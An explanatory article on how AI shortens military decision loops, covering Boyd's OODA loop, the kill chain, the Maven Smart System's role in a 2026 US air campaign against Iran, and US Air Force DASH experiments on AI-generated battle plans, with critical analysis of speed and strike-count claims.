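# AI and decision loops in warfare: targeting, simulation, autonomous weapons and who gains the advantage

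## What a decision loop is and what it means to control one

A decision loop is the repeated cycle in which a person or an organisation observes a situation, interprets it, decides what to do and acts. The action changes the situation, so the cycle begins again. In war the loop runs at every level, from a tank crew that may complete it in seconds to a headquarters that may take hours or days. Artificial intelligence (AI) now does part of the work at each stage. Software picks out possible targets in images, drafts plans, runs simulated battles and steers some weapons through the final part of an attack. Armed forces hope AI will give them decision advantage, the ability to reach good decisions sooner than the opponent and act on them in time.

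### Boyd's loop

The best-known account of the cycle comes from John Boyd (1927–1997), a US Air Force colonel and fighter pilot, who divided it into the four steps that give the OODA loop its name (observe, orient, decide, act). Boyd published nothing formally and spread his ideas through more than 1,500 briefings, which partly explains why people still argue over what he meant. Brown and Osinga (2025), in *Snowmobiles and Grand Ideals*, transcribe the surviving recordings and trace the ideas back to air combat. Boyd attributed American success in the Korean War to good training, a cockpit with a clear view and an aircraft that could switch manoeuvres faster than the Soviet-built MiG-15. In the mid-1970s he extended this argument to war in general, claiming that a side that works at a faster tempo than its opponent looks unpredictable and so causes confusion.

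Military planners mostly kept the part about tempo. In 1996 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff policy paper *Joint Vision 2010* promised "OODA-loop dominance", meaning forces that could go through the four steps much faster than their opponents.

That reading leaves out most of what Boyd said about the second step, orientation, in which people interpret incoming information. They might judge that a radar return is a bomber, or that a quiet sector is a trap. Their upbringing, culture, past experience and present circumstances shape the interpretation, and Boyd held that it then affects every other step, including where they look next, which options occur to them and how they carry out the one they choose. He called orientation the *Schwerpunkt*, a German military term for the main point of effort. A force with a wrong picture of the battle gains nothing by deciding quickly, because it only acts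 on its mistake sooner.

If orientation matters that much, it is also the thing to attack. Boyd wanted commanders to create mismatches between the events opponents see or imagine and the events they must respond to in order to survive. Quick action, feints, variety and irregular timing all help. Brown and Osinga point out that even a high tempo becomes a pattern the enemy can learn if it never changes.

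In *Speed versus Quickness*, Spinney, one of Boyd's closest associates, gives an example in which the slower side wins. Side A spends months persuading side B to expect an attack in one place, monitors how far B believes it, and strikes somewhere else. B has the faster loop but uses it to rush in the wrong direction. Spinney compares this to the Normandy landing of June 1944. The Allies invented an army under General Patton to suggest a landing at the Pas-de-Calais, and they could check whether the Germans believed it because they were reading German codes. The German high command held back its tank reserves long enough for the Allies to secure a beachhead. In Spinney's account, German units on the ground had the faster loops throughout, yet the Allies kept the initiative. Six months later, the Allies lost this advantage when the Germans organised the Ardennes offensive over secure land lines.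 The Allies had come to depend on knowing what the enemy was thinking and did not foresee the attack.

### The kill chain and the staff plan

Boyd's loop is a general description of thinking against an opponent. Armed forces also have written procedures, and these are where the software goes.

The kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to attacking it and assessing the result. The Lightning Press' *C-UAS Kill Chain (F2T2EA)*, a commercial restatement of US doctrine, lists six: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. To "fix" is to establish what the object is and where it is, and to "target" is to choose a means of attack and get approval for it. The official manual on joint targeting, *JP 3-60* (2018), uses these steps for dynamic targeting, which deals with targets found too late for the planned schedule. Deliberate targeting is much slower. The U.S. Air Force's *Air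 Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* describes it as supporting plans for 72 to 96 hours ahead. It follows a six-stage cycle that starts with the commander's objectives and ends with an assessment of the strikes. According to the same publication, targeting and assessment account for most of the intelligence a joint force must collect, which helps explain why they attracted automation early.

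Staff planning is the other procedure. The US Army's version, the military decision-making process, has seven steps: receive the mission, analyse it, develop courses of action, analyse them, compare them, approve one and write the orders. A course of action is a candidate plan for which forces do what, where and when. *Military Decision-Making Process* (Kuczynski, 2023) presents the procedure as a way for a staff to apply both doctrine and creative thinking to a problem before the commander decides. Although the steps are set out in sequence, the procedure also loops in practice. The US Army's *Staff Processes in LSCO Part III*, on planning in large-scale combat, describes divisions repeating it throughout an operation.

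The three schemes correspond roughly as follows. The match is weakest in the second row because neither procedure has a separate step for interpretation.

| OODA step | Kill chain | Staff planning | Work that AI can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observe | Find, track, assess | Receive the mission, gather reports | Search images and signals, flag objects, follow them |
| Orient | Fix, part of target | Analyse the mission | Combine sources, summarise reports, predict enemy behaviour |
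| Decide | Target | Develop, analyse, compare and approve courses of action | Propose and rank options, simulate outcomes |
| Act | Engage | Write the orders | Draft orders, guide a weapon, select its target |

Every row involves AI. In *Mitigating the Risks of AI-Driven OODA Loops in Military Decision-Making*, Raska (2025) describes present systems as combining data and supporting decisions, with partial automation where time is short. Raska expects future systems to decide and act at machine speed under limited human oversight.

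People disagree most about whether AI should do the orienting. Johnson (2022), in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, argues that machines cannot reliably interpret a strategic situation, because war keeps producing cases unlike those in the training data and the enemy reacts to whatever one does. On this view, the spread of AI makes human judgement more important. Raska worries about a "digital fog of war", in which several AI systems of uneven reliability each reconstruct the same event and nobody is sure which version to believe. Johnson's claim about what machines cannot do is weaker now than when he made it. He was writing before the current language models (AI systems trained on text that can answer questions and draft plans), which can read conflicting reports and offer an interpretation of a case nobody has described before. His point about the enemy holds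 up much better. An opponent who studies how a model interprets evidence can feed it misleading evidence, much as the Allies did to the German high command in 1944, and a faster model will only reach the wrong conclusion sooner.

### How much is left to a person

A decision-support system, however capable, proposes targets, plans or assessments and leaves a person to accept or reject them. One example is the Pentagon's Maven Smart System, which helps staff to find targets. An autonomous weapon, once someone has activated it, selects and attacks targets without further action by an operator. The distinction depends on who or what makes the last decision before the attack, so even a simple weapon that attacks whatever matches a stored signature is autonomous.

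The usual vocabulary for human involvement has three terms:

- *In the loop*: a person must approve each attack.
- *On the loop*: a person can supervise and stop attacks, which otherwise go ahead.
- *Out of the loop*: a person does neither.

On the loop is the natural arrangement for missile defence, where waiting for approval might mean waiting too long.

Terms such as "in the loop" and "on the loop" describe who has the formal power to approve or stop an attack, but not how much time or information that person has. A supervisor with two seconds to stop an attack is on the loop just as much as one with ten minutes. An officer who approves every recommendation unread is still in the loop, even though automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, may have reduced the approval to a formality. One mission can also mix the categories, as when a person approves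 the launch and the weapon picks its own target on arrival.

### The arithmetic of speed

If the stages of a loop follow one another, the loop time is their sum:

T = t₁ + t₂ + … + tₙ

Making stage *i* faster by a factor *k* saves tᵢ(1 − 1/k) and nothing more. Computer engineers know the same result as Amdahl's law.

In a hypothetical example, a headquarters takes 40 minutes to analyse a possible target and 15 minutes to approve the attack, and the weapon takes 5 minutes to fly there. Approval takes a quarter of the total 60 minutes. The headquarters then gets software that does the analysis ten times faster.

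| Invented case | Analysis | Approval | Flight | Total (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 40 | 15 | 5 | 60 |
| Analysis 10 times faster | 4 | 15 | 5 | 24 |
| Analysis 100 times faster | 0.4 | 15 | 5 | 20.4 |
| Analysis 10 times faster, approval halved | 4 | 7.5 | 5 | 16.5 |
| Analysis 10 times faster, no approval | 4 | 0 | 5 | 9 |

A tenfold gain in one stage makes the whole loop two and a half times as fast, and approval now takes 63% of the loop's time. The bottleneck has moved from the analysts to the person who approves. A second tenfold gain from better software would save under four minutes, while halving the approval time would save seven and a half. That difference puts pressure on the reviewer even if nobody in this headquarters wants to sideline them.

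Human review gets harder as the number of targets grows. An analysis cell that handles one case at a time used to produce three targets every two hours and now produces fifteen an hour. A single reviewer who spends 15 minutes on each can review only four an hour. The headquarters must then let eleven cases an hour pile up, find more reviewers, or cut the review to four minutes per case.

In real loops, stages overlap, and a reviewer can start reading before the analysis is complete. Bad analysis also adds time. If the reviewer sends back half of the fast proposals and each goes through analysis and approval again, the average loop rises from 24 minutes to 43. The full 36-minute saving would matter for a vehicle about to drive off, but not for a bridge on the target list for four days from now.

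### Is faster better, and does the model scale?

Writers on military AI have repeatedly objected to treating speed as a goal. *Speeding Up the OODA Loop with AI* (Daniels, 2021) argues that a good decision at the right moment is better than a quick one, and that a force can go through its own loop so fast that it loses track of what the opponent is doing. People who talk of outpacing the enemy's loop also tend to assume that the enemy thinks and decides as they do. *Decision Advantage in Cognitive Warfare, Part 1* (Murray, Annett and Giordano, 2026) describes the difficulty as one of alignment, since a decision based on a single snapshot may be out of date by the time anyone carries it out. But waiting for a better picture may mean losing the chance to act. The paper's argument is conceptual, with no measurements behind it, and concerns contests over what people believe, but the same trade-off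 applies to decisions about a moving column of trucks.

Another complaint is that Boyd applied a model of a duel between two pilots to armies. Unlike a lone pilot, a campaign involves thousands of people deciding at different speeds with different information, and Daniels notes that the points at which something can go wrong multiply with scale. Brown and Osinga report harsher criticisms. In 2001, J. P. Storr denied that OODA loops exist in real command, where many decision processes run at the same time. Others object that Boyd never tested the idea and chose historical examples that suited it.

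Boyd's main briefing, *Patterns of Conflict*, gives each level of an army its own loop, with longer loops at higher levels. The quick rhythm of the small units has to fit inside the slower rhythm of the large ones, or the whole army loses cohesion. Boyd recommended going through the loop faster only when he was writing about tactics, and even there he also asked for irregularity and concealment. At the level of strategy, he cared about which side could keep adapting.

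This answers the charge that Boyd thought only about speed, but it is a weaker answer to the charge that nobody has tested his ideas. The claim that the side that adapts better wins is hard to disprove, because people can usually decide afterwards which side adapted better. Johnson defends the loop more modestly, as a helpful analogy rather than a rigorously tested model, and that seems about right. The loop is useful for asking where in a headquarters an error might enter or a delay build up, but it is not evidence that the faster side wins. The speed-only version that critics attack did go into *Joint Vision 2010*, and Daniels finds it again in the case for military AI, even if Boyd is the wrong person to blame for it.

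### Three meanings of control

People who argue over who controls a decision loop are often talking about different things.

One kind of control is a person's control over a decision, which requires that the person understands what the system proposes, has time to consider it and can stop it by refusing. Daniels notes that states and international bodies have asked for "meaningful human control" or appropriate human judgement over AI-enabled weapons, so that a human remains answerable for a targeting error. A person can be in the loop without having this control, as when an officer approves a proposal without reading it.

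Another kind of control is a state's ability to speed up, slow down or stop the fighting in a war. In Spinney's account, the Allies had this control in June 1944 even though their decision loops were slower. He also quotes a North Vietnamese saying, "the Americans may control the clocks, but we control the time." A government can lose control of the pace while its officers keep full control over individual strikes, carefully approving each one but at a rate the enemy's speed forces on them.

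The supplier of the software holds the last kind of control. Whoever builds and maintains a model can decide what it will refuse to do, change its behaviour with an update, or withdraw it, within the limits of the contract and the law. Armies have long depended on manufacturers for spare parts, but a manufacturer cannot alter a shell it has already delivered. If a model runs on the supplier's servers, the supplier can change it overnight, and the commander who makes the final decision on every strike may have no say in the change.

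## Finding targets: the Maven Smart System and the 2026 Iran war

The Pentagon's main tool for shortening the early stages of the kill chain is the Maven Smart System, a decision-support system that runs on software from the data company Palantir. Every US combatant command (a headquarters that directs operations in a region or a field such as space) now uses it. Its largest test so far is the air war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. Officials credit the system with much of the campaign's pace, but they have published very little that outsiders could use to check this claim. Public knowledge comes from official speeches, Palantir's demonstrations and the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson. Many other accounts draw on her book *Project Maven* (2026), so accounts that agree are often repeating one source.

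### One detection, from sensor to strike

On a summer evening in 2020, soldiers of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps studied satellite images in a command post in North Carolina. A program had already scanned the images and suggested a target, a decommissioned tank. The soldiers agreed, and the system sent a message to a truck-mounted rocket launcher, according to OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024). A detection still follows roughly that path today, with far more data coming in and more software between the steps.

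The fullest public description of Maven is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, published by CSIS, a Washington think tank. Maven's inputs include drone video, satellite and ground radar, intercepted signals and written documents. Central Command (CENTCOM), the US headquarters for the Middle East, drew on 179 separate sources in 2024. No staff could review all of it. In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite company, told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's imagery. At that rate, keeping up with Maxar alone would take about 31,000 analysts.

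Computer vision models therefore search the images first. They look for the kinds of object they have learned to recognise from labelled pictures, and a yellow box appears around each possible target on the user's screen. In video, the software judges each frame separately, so it may recognise a truck in one frame and miss it in the next. Manson told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that the marks in early versions flickered on and off and distracted the people watching. The shape of the mark also mattered, because a solid blob could hide whatever a man was carrying on his shoulder.

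The detection then goes onto a shared map, where an analyst can see whether an intercepted signal or a radar return came from the same spot, and where friendly forces and civilians are. Staff used to do this across eight or nine separate systems, copying detections from one to another by hand. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, said in March 2026 that analysts once spent 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. If so, software that only collected the data could make them up to 33 times as fast without any AI. Part of the gain that people attribute to AI probably comes from ordinary data engineering. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, comes close to conceding this in *Written Statement for the Record* (2026), telling a House subcommittee that the best computer vision models "mean nothing inside a broken workflow".

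An analyst then accepts or rejects the label. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024) describes soldiers identifying and locating each candidate target, dropping those they may not lawfully attack, ranking the rest and sending a request up the chain of command. Soldiers can choose which algorithms to use, and some switched algorithms off when they noticed accuracy falling.

There are now fewer of these human steps. Manson said on GZERO World's *AI Goes to War* (2026) that the 18th Airborne Corps showed her a version of its decision cycle that once had people at six points. With AI, it needed nobody at three of them, and at a fourth a person could only supervise and intervene, which left two with a person in the loop.

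Once a target passes the checks, the software finds the aircraft or launchers that could attack it and ranks them by time to strike, distance and fuel. The user picks one, sends the order from the same screen and watches the result through the same feeds. The damage assessment goes back into the system. According to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026), the software can then review it and produce a new target list within minutes.

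### What language models add

Computer vision can find a launcher in an image but cannot read a written report about one. Claude, a language model made by the AI company Anthropic, has read such reports since Anthropic and Palantir announced a partnership in November 2024, though a dispute with the Pentagon in 2026 made its future in that role uncertain.

Users can ask the system questions in plain language instead of searching several databases. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, told Manson that language models can also find patterns over time in thousands of detections, such as the same vehicles returning to one depot every few days. The models also help analysts interpret the enemy's intentions and draft possible courses of action. CSIS also describes more routine uses that may save just as much time, such as helping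 staff apply the rules on which intelligence the United States may share with an ally.

Manson has described the part language models play in targeting in two slightly different ways. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), she says that they speed up the processes that lead to a decision but don't find targets through computer vision. On GZERO World, she said they help with the "find and fix" part of the cycle. Both can be true if the language models find things in text and in lists of detections while the vision software searches the images.

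It is hard to tell how much the staff relied on them in Iran. Breaking Defense's *'Insatiable appetite' for AI* reports that peak daily use rose by 4,425%, or about 45-fold, and at one point reached about 20 billion tokens, the small chunks of text that language models read and write. The Pentagon declined to give examples of what this text was used for in the war. It may have included both target lists and summaries of supply reports.

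### From drone video to a program of record

Project Maven began in April 2017 with the narrow public purpose of searching drone video. The military had far more footage than people to watch it, and by Manson's account analysts were looking at perhaps 4% of it. Cukor persuaded Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, that software could do the first search. In *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Manson's book, Kraus (2026) recounts that a colleague of Cukor's paid a start-up $120,000 to train a demonstration model, which put a white dot on the screen whenever a certain object appeared. Manson found that the project's backers already had much larger ambitions, including weapons that would eventually need no operator.

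Operators in the first deployment, in Somalia at the end of 2017, found the software useless and disconnected it. They began using it again after a Maven contractor had worked alongside them for a while, and during one raid an algorithm spotted a person hiding in bushes whom all the human screeners had missed. Even then, more than half of the detections were wrong. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) found no evidence that the early use of AI in Somalia reduced civilian harm.

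Google was the project's most important early partner. In 2018 its employees protested against work on a weapons-related programme, and the company decided not to renew its contract, which expired in 2019. Cukor had wanted Google to build what he thought of as a Google Earth for war. He took the idea to Palantir, whose prototype beat those of a few other organisations and became the Maven Smart System. The 18th Airborne Corps began trying it for targeting in 2020.

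The system's first sustained use in a large war was in Ukraine. From 2022 the corps used it to find Russian equipment and passed the locations to Ukrainian forces as "points of interest", a phrase that avoided calling them targets. On some days it passed on 70, and on the busiest day 267. The Pentagon then quickly expanded the system's use. Albon (2024), in *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*, reports a five-year contract to extend it to thousands of users at five combatant commands. On 9 March 2026, ten days into the Iran war, Deputy Secretary of Defense Steve Feinberg ordered the Pentagon to make it a program of record, a formally approved programme with its own place in the budget.

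The system had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. A senior Pentagon official put the figure at about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 that September, according to *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). Many of the new users may not work on targeting. Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* reports that Stanley's office is extending the system to logistics, supply chains and budgeting. The number of users is therefore becoming a poorer guide to how the military finds targets.

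### How much faster?

The best-known evidence of a productivity gain comes from Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises that the 18th Airborne Corps started in 2020 as a table-top game. The corps now runs them three times a year, according to the US Army's *Scarlet Dragon links military, industry to test artificial intelligence for warfighters*. The exercises progress from simple simulations to live fire at practice targets. Probasco reports that the corps' targeting cell, with about 20 people, matched the performance of the cell that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The 2003 cell had more than 2,000 staff and a reputation as the most efficient in US military history.

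Taken at face value, this is a hundredfold reduction in the people needed. But Probasco does not say how performance was measured, and she deliberately leaves out operational details. Her study relies on interviews with people who built, managed or used the system, and on a visit to one development exercise. In exercises, moreover, nobody seriously tries to hide the targets, deceive the software or shoot back.

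The 2003 figure may also be a poor comparison. The US Air Force's *Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2003), a collection of statistics from the invasion, puts the staff of the entire air operations centre at 1,966 on 21 March 2003. If the "more than 2,000" refers to that centre, as seems likely because the numbers are so close, most of those people were not choosing urgent targets. The staff also scheduled tankers, managed airspace and planned a campaign of more than 41,000 sorties (single flights by one aircraft). Urgent targeting was a small part of the centre's work, with 156 missions against leaders, terrorists and weapons of mass destruction and 686 against other targets that were mobile or otherwise important in 30 days, about 28 a day in all. Doing as much with 20 people would be a real achievement, but a much smaller one than running an entire air war with them.

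The Army wants much more than this. Its leaders hope firing units will make 1,000 good decisions an hour, counting both the targets they choose and those they dismiss. If 20 people split the work in parallel, each has 72 seconds per decision.

An anonymous official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency also told Manson that language models made targeting five times as fast, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026) describes the gain from language models as a rise from around 1,000 targets a day to 5,000. Together, the two multipliers imply a fiftyfold increase from about 100 targets a day. Nobody has published the measurements behind these numbers. They also refer to how many targets the system can process, and US forces in Iran struck far fewer than 5,000 in a day.

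Stanley's own figures are hard to reconcile with these, or with each other. In his statement to Congress, he described targeting timelines shrinking "from days into seconds", but also the time needed to synchronise targeting across CENTCOM's region falling from weeks to hours. For example, going from one day to ten seconds would be more than 8,000 times faster, while going from two weeks to eight hours would be 42 times faster. Presumably he meant different parts of the process, with some very fast steps inside a loop that still takes hours.

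### Thirteen thousand targets

US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in Iran in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in the first 38 days, an average of about 340 a day. Stanley and other officials cite these numbers as proof that the system works.

*Record pace of strikes in Iran bombing campaign* (2026), by Airwars, a group that records civilian harm, compares the opening of the campaign with earlier wars and warns that armed forces release three different figures: targets hit, strikes carried out and munitions dropped. One strike may use several munitions, and one target may need several strikes. For Iraq in 2003, the US Air Force used a fourth measure, the number of aim points at which individual weapons were directed.

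| Campaign | What was counted | Period | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran 2026, US forces | Targets | First 24 hours | Over 1,000 |
| Iran 2026, US forces | Targets | Next 76 hours | About 315 |
| Iran 2026, US forces | Targets | 38 days | About 340 |
| Iraq 2003, US-led coalition | Aim points | 30 days | 663 |
| Iraq 2003, without kill boxes and close air support | Aim points | 30 days | 144 |
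| Gaza 2023, Israel | Targets | First 23 days | About 480 |
| Lebanon 2024, Israel | Targets | First 24 hours of escalation | 1,600 |

The row for all of Iraq in 2003 suggests that such a pace is possible without AI. The coalition had no system like Maven, yet it hit nearly twice as many aim points a day as US forces hit targets in Iran. A target can contain several aim points, but in Iran the two numbers may have been close. FDD's Long War Journal (2026) quotes CENTCOM's commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, as saying that US forces struck nearly 2,000 targets with more than 2,000 munitions in the first 100 hours. If the number of munitions was only slightly above 2,000, US forces used about one per target.

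However, the 2003 coalition was also fighting on the ground, and 78% of its aim points came from close air support for troops or from kill boxes, areas in which aircrews attacked the enemy forces they found. Without those aim points, the average drops to 144 a day, well under half the rate in Iran. Neither average is fully comparable with the Iran figure, and whether the 2026 campaign was faster depends on which one is used.

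### "Nearly double" and "tenfold"

The Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare* quotes Cooper's widely circulated claim about the first 24 hours, that "we're nearly double the scale" of the "shock and awe" bombing that opened the 2003 invasion of Iraq. He did not say what he was counting. FDD's Long War Journal took him to mean firepower, while the Washington Examiner's *War with Iran sees several historical firsts* cites US officials as saying the number of sorties doubled. A doubling in targets would also fit, since *Shock and Awe Begins* (2003) reports that General Richard Myers, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, spoke of "several hundred targets" for the 2003 opening.

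CSIS makes the other comparison, calling the first day's 1,000 targets a tenfold increase over what was possible before the Maven Smart System. The implied baseline of about 100 targets is an estimate of what a staff could manage in a day without the software, whereas the "nearly double" figure compares two actual opening days.

A limit of 100 targets a day without the software is consistent with US forces hitting several hundred in a day in 2003 if the 100 refers to how many targets a staff can *prepare* in a day. An air force can spend months preparing targets and then strike a large part of the list in one night. Planners did not need to find several hundred targets on the day of the attack in 2003, or 1,000 in 2026.

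### What a strike count measures

US forces spent the first 24 hours working from CENTCOM's long-standing target list, according to CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks*. The first day's pace therefore mainly reflects how many aircraft and missiles the United States could send at once and how long the list already was. The pace then dropped by about two-thirds, and after the tenth day it settled at 300 to 500 targets a day. CSIS attributes the drop partly to tired crews and aircraft needing maintenance, and partly to the original list running out, because staff must identify and validate each new target and plan how to attack it. Israel's 2024 campaign in Lebanon followed the same pattern, with 1,600 targets on the first day and 280 on a day later that week.

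The later weeks are better evidence for the software than the first day. Airwars notes that before October 2023 air forces rarely announced more than 250 targets in a day. It cites reporting by the Israeli magazine *+972* that Israel's air force used to run out of worthwhile targets at 100 to 200 a day, before it brought in an AI system, Habsora, to propose more. CENTCOM kept up more than 300 a day for five weeks, which suggests that it had found a way to refill its list, and AI is a plausible explanation. By July, however, Cooper was reportedly telling Washington that the list of targets in Iran "had been mostly exhausted", according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026).

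Nobody outside the military knows how many of the 13,000 targets were on the list before the war. Even if most were, CENTCOM may have used Maven to build part of that list, since it had been using the system for years. Manson, who has reported closely on Maven, told Hendrix that the 1,000 targets of the first day don't "have to be because of AI". To find out how much AI contributed, an investigator would need to know when each target entered the system, whether software or a person noticed it first, and how long each later step took. Maven probably records much of this already, because it handles the whole sequence on one screen, but the Pentagon has not released those records.

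The count measures throughput, the number of targets that were listed and then struck. It doesn't measure accuracy, because strikes on the wrong building are counted too. The total may well include the strike that hit a girls' school in Minab on the first day. Measuring accuracy would require checking what was actually there for a sample of the strikes. Manson's reporting gives some reason to do this, since she says that computer vision still regularly does worse than a person.

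The count is also a poor measure of military effect. In the White House's breakdown, the 13,000 targets included more than 2,000 connected with command and control, 1,500 with air defence and 1,450 with industry. These figures do not show how many of the sites stopped working or for how long, and an empty storage shed counts as much as a working radar. Steven Feldstein, a former US deputy assistant secretary of state, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". The software helped them strike more targets in a day, but people still had to decide whether hitting those targets would help win the war.

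## Planning: AI-generated courses of action

After a headquarters decides what to attack, its staff work out which aircraft to send, with which weapons, by which route and with what support. Each plan is called a course of action, and staff normally write several so that the commander can choose. Software can now write them in seconds. The best public evidence on the quality of software-written plans comes from the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), a series of experiments that the US Air Force began in 2025.

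### From a commander's intent to a ranked list

A planning tool starts from the commander's intent, a short statement of what the operation should achieve and which risks are acceptable. It also needs data on which forces are available and how well each weapon works against each kind of target. The software then combines these into candidate plans. In Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, an official Air Force account, Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team behind DASH, explains that there are many possible plans because a bomber may be able to approach from several directions, each requiring different tankers, intelligence aircraft and attacks on air defences. A hypothetical mission with four routes, five weapons, three tankers and six take-off times has 360 combinations.

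The tool drops combinations that break a constraint, such as when an aircraft would run out of fuel, arrive too late or take more risk than the commander allows. It ranks the rest, and a person picks or changes one, or rejects them all.

The ranking needs some way to trade one good thing against another. The Air Force has not published its vendors' methods, but Kapanova, Kanhai and colleagues (2026), in *AdvPlan-Bench*, a set of synthetic planning tests, use a simple formula that shows the problem:

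q = 0.5e − 0.3c − 0.2r

Here *e* is effectiveness, *c* is cost and *r* is risk. The table shows the formula's results for two invented plans, and then their results with weights that favour effectiveness.

| Invented plan | e | c | r | Weights 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | Weights 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.17 | **0.46** |
| B | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.2 | **0.22** | 0.41 |

Plan B scores highest with the first set of weights and plan A with the second, although the plans are the same. Whoever turns the commander's intent into numbers therefore strongly influences which plan the commander sees at the top of the list.

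Ohlund expects people to do even less of this work. In SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’*, he says that with a human on the loop, the computer would make, prioritise and sequence all the recommendations, and the person would "just make some final decisions". An officer who must approve each attack is still in the loop by the usual definition, but this officer would have had no part in working out the options.

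### How a DASH experiment works

The Air Force built DASH around a model that splits command and control into 52 decisions. Thirteen belong to battle management, the direction of forces during a fight. DefenseScoop's *Air Force putting AI-based model for battle management decisions through its paces* explains how one decision feeds the next. Staff decide whether an object should become a target, then which weapon system suits it best, and then what else the attack needs. Each of the three DASH rounds in 2025 tested software for one of these decisions.

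According to DefenseScoop's *Air Force experimenting with AI microservices during new battle management wargame series*, officers first fight a simulated battle with their usual tools to set a baseline. Teams of programmers then spend two weeks writing software to help the officers and testing it in similar battles. The events take place in an unclassified office in Las Vegas, so companies can take part without getting their software certified for secret networks.

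In the Air Force's DASH-1 experiment in April 2025, the software helped staff decide what they could do about each object. Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment* reports that staff using it made decisions seven times as fast and found three times as many valid solutions, while the machines made errors about as often as people. The staff had first gone through a similar battle without AI, so some of the gain may have come from practice.

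### Ten plans in eight seconds

DASH-2, in July 2025, focused on matching weapons to targets. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports, citing Major General Robert Claude, that staff made three courses of action in about 16 minutes and the software made ten in about eight seconds. The software was therefore about 400 times as fast per plan, taking 0.8 seconds compared with 320 for staff.

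Other officials gave different numbers for the same experiment. In DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*, Ohlund says the machines were sixteen times as fast, and one participant remembers the baseline as ten minutes. Working sixteen times as fast would cut 16 minutes to one minute, not eight seconds. Ohlund may have been averaging over several tools or tasks, but the Air Force has not explained the difference.

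Checking the plans after the eight seconds also takes time. An officer who checks all ten loses the whole time saving if each check takes more than about 95 seconds. An officer who checks only the top three can spend more than five minutes on each before losing it, but the ranking has to be good enough to put the best plan among those three.

Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions for roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. No officer will read 300 plans, and many were probably small variations on each other. Kapanova and colleagues found something similar in synthetic tests that generated eight candidate plans and scored each on two measures. On average, about six of the eight scored no better on either measure than some other plan in the set.

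Claude said the machine's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". The official account, the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*, reports that they were about as accurate as people's. Both can be right, since people also make bad plans. About 70% of the recommendations from one company's tool were valid, and Ohlund said a single fix to the algorithm would have raised this to more than 90%. At 300 options per problem, that would cut the invalid ones from about 90 to fewer than 30.

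### The weapon that could not see through cloud

In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Claude gave an example of what went wrong. The software might propose a weapon with an infrared sensor on a day too cloudy for the sensor to work. A reviewer could easily miss this, because the plan has a suitable aircraft, a real weapon and a target within range.

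Lieutenant Colonel Shawn Finney, who commanded the squadron that hosts DASH, told DefenseScoop that such errors arose because the Air Force had not given the software any variables for weather, which a person would consider without being told. Claude added that two weeks of coding left no time to build in all the checks.

The War Zone's headline calls the results hallucinations, which normally means that an AI system made something up. Here the software seems to have worked correctly from an incomplete description of the world. A language model less prone to making things up would not have fixed that, because somebody had to enter the weather and write a rule connecting cloud to infrared sensors. Without that rule, the tool's own validity check would also pass the plan.

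### DASH-3: 97% against 48%

In autumn 2025, American, Canadian and British staff took part in DASH-3, a test in which people and AI tools generated complete courses of action. The problems included planning an airstrike, moving aircraft away from a damaged base and protecting a disabled navy ship. According to Henley, people took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans were "viable and tactically valid", compared with 97% for the best AI tool.

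The speed figures are inconsistent. Ohlund said the tools were "up to 90% faster" and could produce a plan in under a minute, but cutting 90% from 19 minutes leaves 1.9 minutes. If "90% faster" means 1.9 times the speed, planning would still take ten minutes. The baseline may have varied between tasks, but the published account does not give enough detail to tell.

The quality figures need more care. Interviewed for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*, Ohlund was open about their limits. The 97% figure is for the best tool from six companies, and the Air Force has not published an average. That company had first "normalized" the data by hand, adjusting the spreadsheets and translating the written guidance into a form its software could use. The human planners received the same briefing of about 20 pages but had to remember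 it under deliberate time pressure. Most of them knew air operations, but the problems also involved ships, satellites and electronic warfare. One was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare.

An air force can reasonably care more about the best tool than the average one, since it does not have to buy the others. It would still want to see that tool win again on new problems, with data its makers had not cleaned. The 49-point gap also reflects memory and preparation as well as planning skill. Some of this is a real advantage for the machine, because "the computer does not forget", as Ohlund put it, and a war will also bring unfamiliar problems and tired staff.

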